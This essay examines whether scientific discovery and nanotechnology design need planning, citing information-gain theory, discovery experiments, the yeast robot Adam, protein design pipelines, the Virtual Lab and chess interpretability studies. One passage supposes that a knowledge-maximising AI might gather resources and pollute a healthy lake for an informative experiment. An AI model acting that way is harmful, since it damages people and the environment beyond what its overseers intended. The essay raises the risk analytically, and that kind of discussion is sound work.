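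Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could do science just because it could produce plausible hypotheses. In October he complained of "publication factories" that rearrange scientific sentences more skilfully than GPT-3 did but still produce no real progress. Ngo asked him to imagine a later GPT that could hold its own against a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or taken from something it had read. He thought that repeating points it had read would not make it able to do science. Ngo said that requiring new points would set a very high bar, since most professors may never have made a good argument that no other professor had already made.

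Even a new hypothesis can come from habit or luck, so originality isn't proof of planning. Someone still has to find out whether the hypothesis is true, and the file may not contain the answer. If two theories predict the same results for every collision in it, analyzing the file can't tell them apart. The AI can do without planning partly because people did a lot of it before the file existed, when they designed the collider and its detectors and decided which small fraction of the collisions to record.

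### How much an experiment can teach

The statistician Dennis Lindley built on Claude Shannon's theory of communication to propose a measure of how much a scientist can expect to learn from an experiment (*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, 1956). He applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

The measure starts from how uncertain the scientist is. If she gives each hypothesis *h* a probability P(*h*), her uncertainty in bits is:

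H = −Σₕ P(*h*) × log₂ P(*h*)

Two equally likely hypotheses give an uncertainty of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. An experiment *e* might have various results *r*, each of which would leave her with some remaining uncertainty H(*r*). Her expected information gain is her present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she would have left:

Gain(*e*) = H − Σᵣ P(*r* | *e*) × H(*r*)

Anyone who chooses experiments by this formula is doing consequentialist planning in the strict sense. The experiments are the available actions, the outcomes are states of knowledge, and the utility is the amount of uncertainty removed. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) reports that statisticians who leave costs aside usually choose experiments by maximising some measure of information, though they don't all agree on what counts as a valid measure.

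Suppose an ecologist thinks that either a parasite or a pollutant is killing the fish in a lake, and considers the two equally likely. She has two weeks and can take one reading a week with a field kit that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever the cause. A single reading would reduce her uncertainty by 0.12 bits, from 1 to 0.88.

If she takes two independent readings, they will agree 58% of the time, leaving her about 84% sure of the answer, with 0.62 bits of uncertainty. The other 42% of the time they will disagree, and she will be back at 1 bit. Her average remaining uncertainty is 0.58 × 0.62 + 0.42 × 1, or about 0.78 bits, so the two readings reduce her uncertainty by about 0.22 bits.

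She could instead spend the first week building an instrument that gives the right answer 99% of the time. She would learn nothing that week, but one reading in the second week would reduce her uncertainty by 0.92 bits, to 0.08. She would need 24 readings from the field kit to expect to learn as much.

If she looks only one week ahead, she will choose a reading, with a gain of 0.12, over a week of building, with a gain of 0. She will do the same every week and never build the instrument, even if she has a year, because she will always learn a little from another reading.

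Yet she compares predicted results every week. Her mistake is not looking far enough ahead. If she looked two weeks ahead, she would treat the instrument as an instrumental subgoal, worth having only for what it lets her do next.

### Other ways to end up with the instrument

The ecologist could also build the instrument without looking two weeks ahead. She may do it out of habit, because her past projects went better when she sorted out her equipment first. Her supervisor could tell her to build it, and then she would only need to look one week ahead. Or a laboratory could try both methods on a hundred lakes and keep the one that usually left less doubt. Developers do something similar when they score an AI on finished projects instead of on each step.

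But a habit of building first would sometimes be a mistake. An instrument that was right only 75% of the time would gain her 0.19 bits, less than she would get from two readings with the field kit. Building is worthwhile only if the instrument will be right more than about 77% of the time. If it would be right 99% of the time but might not work at all, building is worthwhile only if it has at least roughly a one-in-four chance of working. Nobody can test the instrument before it is built, so someone has to predict how good it will be.

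An experienced engineer or a trained network might make this prediction at a glance. They would still be predicting a result, but without working through a long list of plans. Like other trained habits, this habit would be less reliable with an unfamiliar kind of instrument, and nobody could build a hundred particle colliders to learn which designs were worthwhile.

The case for planning several steps ahead is strongest for building instruments, at least when the instrument is expensive and new. It is weaker for choosing among experiments that take a few minutes, because a scientist can run them all.

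### Finding out and making things happen

A second ecologist might care only about saving the fish. She could treat the lake for the parasite and the pollutant at the same time and never find out which was the problem. An AI that scored its actions by information gained would not treat saving the fish, or any other change to the lake, as an end in itself.

People often confuse these aims. *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes earlier studies in which this happened. In one, children aged ten and eleven had to find out which ingredient made a mixture work, but many acted as though they only had to make it work. In another, people who liked a result tended to keep the suspected cause and change everything else, which is a sensible way to keep getting the result but a poor way to test the cause. Adults were as likely to do this as children.

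An AI that cared only about knowledge could still do harm. It would have a reason to acquire instruments, computing time and more data. It might put the pollutant into a healthy lake to see whether the fish died, since this could be a very informative experiment and Lindley's formula doesn't include the harm to the fish. Its developers could add a penalty for such damage, but only if they anticipated it.

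They would also have to say which questions count. Looking at an unseen coin toss gives a full bit of information, more than the ecologist's best instrument does, so an AI that maximised only information could keep tossing coins. These arguments are about what the formula scores highly, and a real AI trained to do research might not follow it.

### How people search for an explanation

Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, treated discovery as two connected searches, one for a hypothesis and one for an experiment. To watch people do both, they used BigTrak, a toy tank with a keypad for entering short programs, such as "go forward, turn right and fire the cannon". Twenty students learned all the keys except one marked "repeat", which they had to work out by writing programs. Nineteen succeeded within the 45 minutes allowed.

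The repeat key takes a number, N, and makes the tank repeat the last N instructions once. Seventeen of the students first assumed that the number set how many times the tank would repeat something. The program "forward 1, repeat 1" is almost useless for finding out what the key does, because nearly every hypothesis predicts the same movement. "Forward 1, fire 1, turn right 15, repeat 2" is very informative, because only the correct hypothesis, among the eight that students commonly proposed, predicts that the tank will carry out the three instructions and then fire and turn once more.

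Thirteen of the students found the right idea by noticing what happened in an informative experiment of this kind. Before they solved the problem, they ran an average of six experiments without stating any hypothesis. They usually talked about what would happen if they changed the number or the length of the program, so they weren't typing at random, but they didn't have to work out in advance which program would be most informative. With only two things to vary and no harm done by a poor choice, they reached a good one fairly soon. The other seven worked out the right idea by rethinking the results they already had.

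In a second study, ten students had to suggest as many hypotheses as they could before running any experiments. Five named the correct rule at this stage. All ten then solved the problem, after an average of 5.7 experiments, compared with about 15 in the first study. Listing hypotheses first seems to have reduced the number of experiments they needed, though the groups were small.

Dunbar and Klahr also gave the task to 22 children between eight and eleven. Only two found the rule, although fourteen were certain they had. Dunbar and Klahr thought the children did worse than adults mainly because they proposed different hypotheses, stuck with their first general idea of what the number did, and didn't check new hypotheses against earlier results. None of these is a failure to plan ahead. So planning may not be what limits discovery when experiments are quick and harmless.

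A later study, *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995), suggests how planning can turn into habit. More than 100 students investigated a mystery command in a harder computer game about a milk truck. They began with simple programs that took little forethought and later designed careful ones, such as a series of five that differed in only one number. Eventually the students produced these complicated designs very quickly, which Schunn and Klahr took as a sign that they were choosing designs from memory.

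Schunn and Klahr's model of the students includes something like Lindley's calculation. It weighs how likely each experiment is to produce an informative result against how hard it is to design and interpret, then picks the experiment with the highest expected utility. But the model also includes a simpler rule, which is to run an experiment that should show the effect directly. According to Schunn and Klahr, people look for an experiment that will separate rival hypotheses only when they have more than one hypothesis in mind. They also found that people invent new kinds of experiment, mostly by using the same equipment in new ways. Building new equipment is less common, and it wasn't possible in the milk truck game.

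### A robot that studied yeast

A robot called Adam has done much of this work with real organisms. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, used it to search for genes in baker's yeast. Biologists believed that the yeast made certain enzymes, but didn't know which genes were responsible for them.

King and his colleagues gave Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. Its software used the model and databases of known genes to suggest which gene might make a missing enzyme, then deduced what should happen if the suggestion was right. If a gene makes an enzyme that yeast needs for growth, yeast without the gene should grow differently, and adding the right chemical may make up for the loss. Adam's robot arms took the altered yeast from a freezer, grew it alongside normal yeast and measured both. Adam could start more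 than a thousand such experiments a day, each lasting up to five days.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Six others already had strong support in the literature, which Adam's database had missed, so they served as an accidental check on its methods. Because growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, King's team purified the proteins made by three of the genes and confirmed by hand that all three acted as the enzyme Adam had predicted. The team described Adam's discoveries as "modest" but not trivial, and thought that the finding about these three genes might have solved a 50-year-old puzzle.

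Adam therefore chose actions in the real world by working out what each hypothesis predicted, but only within very narrow limits. For each strain of yeast, it could add up to four of six chemicals, which allows 57 combinations, including adding none. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that there might be intermediate systems that "reason about causal impacts across only this one preprogrammed domain". He gave no example, but Adam fits the description well. Unlike the language-model research agents of 2025 and 2026, it worked from a model that people had written, and it couldn't have applied its reasoning to anything except yeast.

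People also did the work that would have required looking further ahead, including building the robot and deciding that the missing enzymes were worth studying. The University of Cambridge credits Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir with helping to build the model of yeast metabolism and designing the basic format of the experiments. King and his colleagues expected critics to say that Adam's discoveries were already implicit in the way people had set up the problem. Adam shows that a machine can choose and run useful experiments with a little planning in a small domain. We can't learn from Adam whether a machine could do so in a field where nobody had prepared the model and the equipment.

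### Choosing a question, and answers to questions nobody asked

Yudkowsky's list of the abilities needed to invent nanotechnology includes working out which questions to ask and being willing to discard the assumptions behind earlier questions. A scientist who chooses questions by planning has to predict whether she can answer them and what the answers would make possible. Habit helps less with these choices because their results come so slowly.

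On the other hand, people can easily keep the job of choosing the research question. King's team gave Adam its question before the work started, and a company could do the same with an AI scientist. But research keeps raising smaller questions, such as whether an odd reading is worth a week's investigation. An AI that had to ask a person about each of these would work much more slowly.

The discovery of the cosmic microwave background shows how much can depend on an odd reading. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Labs, were preparing an antenna to measure faint radio waves from the outskirts of the Milky Way. To check their equipment, they began at a wavelength where they expected almost no signal from that region. Instead they found a faint, steady noise from every part of the sky. They looked for faults in the antenna, taped over its joints, and removed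 pigeons and their droppings, but the noise remained.

At nearby Princeton, Robert Dicke and his colleagues had reasoned that a hot early universe should have left radiation of this kind, and were building an instrument to look for it. When Penzias heard about their work and telephoned Dicke, the two groups realised what the noise was. Penzias and Wilson, who had not been looking for the radiation, later received a Nobel Prize for finding it.

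Penzias and Wilson hadn't foreseen the result, but they had foreseen that their later measurements would be worthless unless they could account for all the noise in the antenna. So they had built a reference source cooled with liquid helium to compare it with, for the same reason the ecologist might spend a week on her instrument. Their checks on the joints and the pigeons were small experiments to separate one explanation from another. An AI could perhaps learn this routine, since careful radio astronomers calibrate every antenna and follow up every unexplained noise. But it wouldn't have learned from the routine that the noise came from the early universe. Dicke's group could explain the noise because they had already worked out what a hot early universe would leave behind, which is a prediction about the world but not a plan for changing it.

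## Which parts of designing nanotechnology need planning

Designing a molecular machine involves several tasks, and some of them take very little foresight, even though the designer always cares what the machine will do. In the past few years, computers have become very good at one of these tasks, designing single proteins.

### From one molecule to a working machine

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. A designer instead starts with what she wants a molecule to do and has to find a sequence that will do it. If she wants a machine made of many molecules, she also has to specify what the whole machine should do, divide it into parts, find a way to assemble them, test the result and redesign whatever fails.

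The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, had trouble with several of these jobs. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, traces its history. The researchers wanted a factory that could build products atom by atom, including copies of itself. They divided the project into four stages and expected to finish three of them by 2023. The first stage was to place carbon atoms precisely on a diamond surface.

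For this they designed a tool shaped like a tiny cage. Two germanium atoms in the cage would hold a pair of carbon atoms, press them onto the diamond and leave them there. Calculations suggested that the tool was stable by itself, but that two loaded tools would fuse if they met, so a factory would have to keep its tools apart. In one set of simulations, the tool also failed to release the carbon atoms four times out of five. A later paper reported that the tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

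An experiment could have settled the matter, but the only team in the collaboration doing experiments, Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months getting a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether a tool had placed its atoms. The team then moved to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond.

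Working out whether one tool is stable takes chemistry and computing power, but no planning. Choosing diamond did need planning, because before spending years on tools for diamond, somebody had to judge whether experimenters could see its surface well enough to test them. According to titotal, only a specialist could have foreseen how hard that would be, and some calculations for silicon might have been useful to the experimenters. A researcher can also choose a material from habit, copying the last project that worked, but this is less reliable when nobody has done anything similar.

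### What *Nanosystems* offers and leaves open

In *Nanosystems*, the book that Yudkowsky took as a model for the finished design, Drexler analysed bearings, gears, mechanical computers and devices that sort and position molecules. He estimated how much the parts would vibrate from heat, how much energy they would waste and how often they would make errors. He also discussed how chemists might get from existing molecules to the first crude machines. The book divides a factory into parts and gives reasons to think they could work, but it doesn't give the position of every atom or a tested series of steps for building the factory.

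Scientists still dispute whether anyone could build one. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, objected that mechanical fingers would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such fingers. Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues (2026), in *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, leave the question open but note that decades of "hard nanotechnology" have produced few working machines of the kind Drexler had in mind. *grey goo is unlikely* lists physical obstacles to tiny self-replicating machines. For example, most 3D printers melt their material, but a microscopic machine couldn't keep one spot hot and the next one cool. titotal guesses that, at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of factory is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all.

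If such a factory is impossible, nobody can use it to test the reader's claim. Proteins and DNA are a better test, because cells already use them in machines that copy themselves, and people have begun to design new ones.

### Generating parts and discarding most of them

*Protein engineering* (2026), a status report on the field, describes the usual way to design a binder (a protein that sticks to a chosen target). The designer picks a spot on the target, generates backbones that would fit against it, finds amino acid sequences that should fold into those backbones, and checks the results by computer.

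Many designers generate the backbones with RFdiffusion, a neural network trained to restore scrambled protein structures. It starts with amino acids in random positions and adjusts them over many steps until they form a plausible backbone. A second network, ProteinMPNN, generates sequences for that backbone. AlphaFold then predicts how each sequence would fold, and the designer discards those whose predicted shape is too far from the intended one. In January 2026, *ProteinDJ* described this kind of process as the state of the art.

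*De novo and scaffold-based design of GDF15 binders* (2026) describes the design of proteins that bind GDF15, a protein involved in the severe weight loss that some cancer patients suffer. RFdiffusion produced 1,728 backbones, and the researchers designed three sequences for each, or 5,184 in all. Only 539 passed the computer checks, and the researchers chose the five best to test in the laboratory.

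This is a search over outcomes in a weak sense. The process predicts a result for each candidate and compares the results, as a chess engine does, but it looks only one step ahead, and the candidates are molecules, not actions. People choose the target, the spot where the binder should attach and the score threshold it must meet. RFdiffusion itself applies a learned procedure that turns each random start into one backbone without comparing finished alternatives. Some newer generators can also search while producing a design.

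How often the designs work depends heavily on the task. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson and colleagues built 96 proteins around a short helix that already binds to MDM2, a protein of interest in cancer treatment. Of these, 55 (57%) showed at least some binding. They also tested 608 designs for symmetrical assemblies of several chains, and at least 87 (14%) closely matched the intended number of chains. For the most elaborate shape, a hollow 20-sided shell, they tested 48 designs and confirmed one.

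These are good results by earlier standards. Older methods generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, or less than 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* (2026). For nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, *BoltzGen* (2025) reports strong binders for two-thirds of the new targets tried, with no more than 15 designs tested per target. In May 2026, *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* compared five current programs on ten problems. Its own program, Genie 3, had the most successes on seven, and BindCraft, which the paper calls the previous leader, had the most on the other three. But success meant passing a computer check, so laboratory tests might change the order.

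A 57% success rate is excellent for one part but far too low for a whole machine that has to work first time. Suppose a machine needs 20 new parts, and each design independently has a 57% chance of working. The chance that all 20 work first time is about one in 70,000. If the designer can test each part separately and replace the failures, she will need about 35 designs on average. Separate testing therefore makes the machine much easier to build, but the parts must also work when she puts them together, and the germanium tools didn't meet that condition.

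DNA is easier to assemble than protein because its two strands pair up according to simple rules. In DNA origami, short strands called staples fold one long strand into a chosen shape. Programs can work out the staples' sequences and predict how stiff the result will be. But Bradford and colleagues note that users of cadnano, the most popular of these programs, still have to think up the overall structure and map it out by hand. Newer programs can start from a drawn or imported 3D shape and do more of the layout, but a person still has to choose a shape that serves some purpose.

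### What Yudkowsky thought would remain

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed on 4 October what inventing nanotechnology would take, Yudkowsky listed abilities well beyond designing parts. He said an inventor would have to choose questions, plan how to answer them, find new ways to represent them, think unconventionally and discard generalisations that had governed earlier answers, all in unfamiliar fields and without a huge supply of training examples. He also expected the work to need concepts that nobody has thought of yet, perhaps equations or other abstractions.

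The only parts that clearly involve planning are choosing questions and working out how to answer them. A new way to represent a problem might come suddenly, as Poincaré's idea did on the bus. Someone might drop an old assumption just because it has failed so often. The diamond project's theorists asked which tool would hold carbon best. Asking which surface experimenters could see would have helped more than a better answer to that question.

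Ngo wasn't sure that new concepts would matter so much. He pointed out that a car has thousands of parts, each with its own job, and suggested that people could build early engines without knowing the deep principles that govern them. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines had to wait for the mathematics of heat, a claim that fits Watt's engine better than Newcomen's. He added that a mechanic can work on an engine without a physics degree only because someone else designed it around principles discovered even earlier.

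But they were arguing about whether engineers need theory, and BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's law shows that theory can come without planning. For planning, it matters more that Newcomen could watch his steam engine run, see what went wrong and change it. Moriarty's team, by contrast, worked for ten months and could barely see the surface it wanted to build on. Builders have more reason to think ahead when they can't learn much from watching their failures.

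### Machines that nobody designed

Living cells are the best counterexample to the reader's claim that designing nanotechnology definitely requires planning. Some bacteria swim by rotating their tails, ribosomes assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and a whole bacterium can repair and copy itself. Evolution produced all of this without predicting anything. Yudkowsky noted in his first conversation with Ngo that natural selection works without the abstract reasoning a biologist needs to understand how an adaptation helps an animal reproduce.

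So a designer who can run enough trials doesn't need foresight. In 1998 the microbiologist William Whitman and colleagues estimated that the world's bacteria and similar microbes produce about 1.7 × 10³⁰ new cells a year. At that rate, they would produce about 6 × 10³⁹ cells in 3.5 billion years. Most would be near copies of their parents, so far fewer would be new designs. But a laboratory that tested 1,000 designs a day for a century would test fewer than 40 million.

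Even evolution couldn't have succeeded by sampling at random. Bradford and colleagues point out that a protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Evolution succeeded because each success became the starting point for further variation.

Designers can copy this method. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for improving enzymes through repeated rounds of mutation and selection. A single test tube can hold billions of variants, and an experimenter can wash away the ones that don't stick to a target. This works well for parts, but it would be much harder to put a billion different half-built factories in a tube and pick out the most promising one.

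A designer who can run few trials can also learn from evolution's trials. AlphaFold and RFdiffusion trained on protein structures that biologists had measured, most of which evolution had produced. Watson and colleagues thought an earlier program had failed at highly symmetrical assemblies partly because the database of measured structures contained so few of them. But their own program, RFdiffusion, could go somewhat beyond its examples. One of the most common folds in nature is a barrel with eight strands and eight helices, and RFdiffusion designed a similar barrel with 18 of each. Microscope images agreed with the design.

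This suggests that habits learned from natural proteins can produce proteins unlike any in nature. Such habits are much less likely to produce diamond machinery, because evolution has produced no examples of it to learn from.

### What nobody has measured

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI can't work out how new molecular machinery behaves without data, however intelligent it is. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works first time, but only because other people have thoroughly studied every component. Nobody has such well-studied components for nanomachines. Physicists know the relevant laws, but using them to simulate a large system exactly would take far too much computation. The AI would therefore need good laboratories to run experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

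In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal adds that a high-quality quantum simulation can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. A program learning Go can play 100,000 games a minute, or about a billion in a week, while a nanotechnology program might get the result of one simulation in that time. Training by trial and error therefore suits Go much better.

Yudkowsky replied to *Making Nanobots* that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could predict the folding of proteins specially chosen to be predictable, but AlphaFold later did this for natural proteins in general. He thought a superintelligence could likewise choose designs that were easy to predict.

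His reply is a good reason not to call a calculation impossible just because it looks messy. But he also said that AlphaFold had found its patterns in "an existing database of biological proteins". Experimenters had spent about half a century filling that database, and nobody has a similar one for germanium-tipped tools. Another reply in the discussion pointed out that proteins have simple building blocks, and that predicting a protein's shape is not enough to tell us what the protein does.

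A more optimistic commenter quoted Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, which argues that engineers don't need complete knowledge. Water comes out of the tap even though nobody can predict the turbulence inside the pipe. Engineers leave margins for error, and they can seal delicate machinery in a clean box to protect it from unpredictable conditions outside. Drexler wrote that "scientists seek the unknown, while engineers avoid it." A designer who sticks to well-understood parts might need far fewer experiments than a scientist exploring the same field. But someone first has to find out which parts are dependable, and engineers ran many experiments before they had a reliable transistor.

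The lack of data makes it less likely that an AI could invent a nanofactory by thought alone. It also makes the choice of experiments more important. Suppose a laboratory takes a month to build and test each prototype. In ten years it can try only 120, so it needs most of them to be informative. It could choose among them by expected information gain, and the best use of the first year might be to build a better microscope. So the lack of data strengthens the case that inventing nanotechnology takes planning, but the people who run the laboratory could do that planning instead of the AI.

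### Combining narrow tools

Ngo was fairly persuaded that AlphaFold can't invent new concepts, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems. For example, if they didn't have enough simulations, they could train another narrow system to help. Yudkowsky answered that a civilisation without enough samples to train its AI can't fix this by training another AI to generate them, because it lacks the samples to train that one too.

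This is right when the second system would need the same missing measurements. But sometimes people have a slow calculation they trust and can train a network to imitate it more quickly. According to titotal, machine learning can already speed up some quantum calculations this way, but not all. People can't use such a network to find errors in the slow calculation it was trained to imitate.

Ngo also said that people would fill in whatever the AIs couldn't do. Yudkowsky partly agreed. Before AGI, he expected industries in which people did most of the work and an AI did one thing, and he thought their owners would take the profits and not attempt anything more ambitious. He didn't expect early systems to do wholly new things that need many different abilities people lack. Drexler has taken the idea of combining tools further than Ngo, proposing that AI could consist of many limited services.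 Thinking about nanotechnology made Ngo find a sudden jump at the arrival of general intelligence more plausible. It also made him expect general intelligence to arrive later, with more time to do interesting things with narrow AI first.

The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025, is a small test of how far this approach can go. Language models direct several narrow tools, and people do the remaining work. The team at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub wanted proteins that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) explains that a person gave this problem to a language model acting as principal investigator. That model then set up other language models as specialists in immunology, computational biology and machine learning.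 Another model, the critic, looked for mistakes.

The models decided in meetings to work on nanobodies instead of ordinary antibodies. Their stated reason was that nanobodies are smaller and therefore easier to model reliably on a computer, which looks like choosing an approach by its predicted results. They also chose to modify four existing nanobodies instead of inventing new ones (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*). They then set up a sequence of tools in which a protein language model suggested plausible mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each nanobody would fit against the virus, and the program Rosetta estimated how tightly it would bind. A weighted score combined the three results.

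The process produced 92 designs, which John Pak's laboratory at the Biohub made and tested. Kim and colleagues report that more than 90% were soluble proteins, but only two gained useful new binding. One bound to two recent variants and still bound to the original strain. The other bound to one recent variant that its parent couldn't bind to, and bound to the original strain better than its parent did. Nobody had yet shown that either would stop an infection or be safe as a medicine. The team also fed the laboratory results back to the models to improve the designs.

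CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that human researchers wrote only about 1% of the words in the conversations. This figure understates what people contributed, because setting a goal takes few words. People also told the models to avoid ideas that the laboratory couldn't afford to test, supplied the tools the models asked for and did all the physical work. Dividing the models into specialists and a critic mattered too. Kim and colleagues report that groups of models without such roles repeated themselves and often failed to agree on a workable strategy.

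The Virtual Lab did a modest version of what Yudkowsky said would remain. It turned a broad goal into smaller questions and arranged tools to answer them. But it worked in a field with well-studied molecules, ready-made software and quick laboratory tests, and it didn't need a new concept. Biologists had been writing about the advantages of nanobodies for years, and the transcripts of the language models' meetings would look much the same whether the models compared the likely results of using nanobodies and antibodies or repeated a familiar argument for nanobodies from their training data.

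## What trained AI systems show

A transcript records what a language model wrote, but not how it produced the text. To learn whether a trained network plans, researchers have to know how it was built or measure what happens inside it. Much of this work has been on chess and rhyming poetry, where good answers are easy to tell from bad ones. This research helps show how far trained habit can go without planning, and whether systems plan without being told to.

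### Playing chess from habit

Most strong chess programs search through possible moves and replies, and use a neural network to judge the positions they reach. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without the search. They took 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move, and the resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one computer about 24 years.

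Researchers trained networks to predict the chess engine Stockfish's estimate of how good a move is, given only the position and the move. The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To play, their program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the one with the highest score. The code they wrote does not work through what the opponent might do next.

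The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. In chess, a network with one parameter for every 57 training examples did much of what a rulebook would do, although Yudkowsky had argued that a rulebook for a complicated world would need an unmanageable number of rules.

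Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299, while Stockfish, given a twentieth of a second per move, was rated 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest reasons why the network's rating was higher against people. People tend to resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two ratings may not be on quite the same scale.

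The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When several moves all lead to a nearly certain win, it gives them all the top score. It has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start one winning manoeuvre, switch to another on the next turn, and end up drawing or losing. To address this, the researchers had Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated its five best moves as more than 99% certain to win and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little help from search. A scientist with the same weakness might keep switching between promising projects without finishing any.

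Choosing the highest-scoring move is still consequentialist planning in the strict sense, since the program compares predicted results, although it looks at only one move at a time. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a move directly, without comparing predicted results. In tests with smaller networks, this version solved 65.7% of the puzzles, against 83.3% for the version that scores every move. But it had learned from fewer examples, about 530 million, and further tests with equal amounts of data suggested that this explained most of the difference. So a network can play quite good chess without comparing its options.

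Both versions learned from a program that searches. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong teacher from the start and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that teacher. An unsolved area of science has no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish that can score every possible next experiment.

### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

This chess program has no built-in search, but training could have produced search inside the network. The network processes a position in a series of layers, so later layers could work out the consequences of moves that earlier layers picked out. Ruoss and colleagues tested networks of equal size but different depth. Those with 8 or 16 layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 solved at most 55%. We would expect this result if the network looked ahead internally, but depth could also help in other ways.

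In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested directly for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but they removed the search and studied the network alone, which has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move that depends on the first.

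The researchers used a technique called activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, perhaps with one piece added, then copied the network's internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the network's answer changed a lot, those values must have held information it needed. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its values in one of the later layers typically reduced a 50% probability of choosing the right first move to 13%. Replacing the values for the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, would typically have reduced it only to about 37%.

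They also found how some of this information travels. The network passes information between squares using about 1.5 million connection strengths, which it recalculates for each position. One of them often links the destination of the second move back to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less.

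In another test, the researchers tried to stop the network from working out what the second move would achieve. If that move put a rook on a certain square, for example, they blocked the information that normally spreads from that square along a rook's lines of attack. This had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking information along the lines of other kinds of piece, or from a random square, had little effect. The network was therefore using its representation of the future position to choose its present move.

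A simple program trained to read the player's second move from the network's internal values, before the first move had been played, was right 92% of the time. The same kind of program was right only 15% of the time with a network that had random parameters, so the program wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

These experiments followed a single line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles to look for such comparison. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often chose the other line. He also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though those of the seventh were faint. How far the network looked ahead varied a great deal with the type of position.

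The network's developers didn't program it to look ahead, but they trained it to match the moves of an earlier version of Leela that used search, so training rewarded it for agreeing with a planner. Jenner and colleagues also caution that they deliberately chose difficult puzzles and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Their result shows that ordinary training can produce internal look-ahead, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

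Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have chosen after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the network finally played a different one. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted towards safer moves. Such moves are usually good, but they were wrong here, and 87% of the puzzles involved sacrificing a piece. When the researchers adjusted the network to counteract its bias towards safer moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

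A single network can contain both a form of planning and habits that override it. Researchers who find look-ahead in an AI system that does science will therefore still have to check whether the system's discoveries depend on that look-ahead.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky whether writing a poem line by line was a central case of planning. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a study of almost exactly this case. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

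The model writes one word at a time, but the researchers found signs of possible rhymes, including "rabbit", inside it at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. This suggests that it didn't write most of the second line before looking for a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When they inserted "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model ended the line with that.

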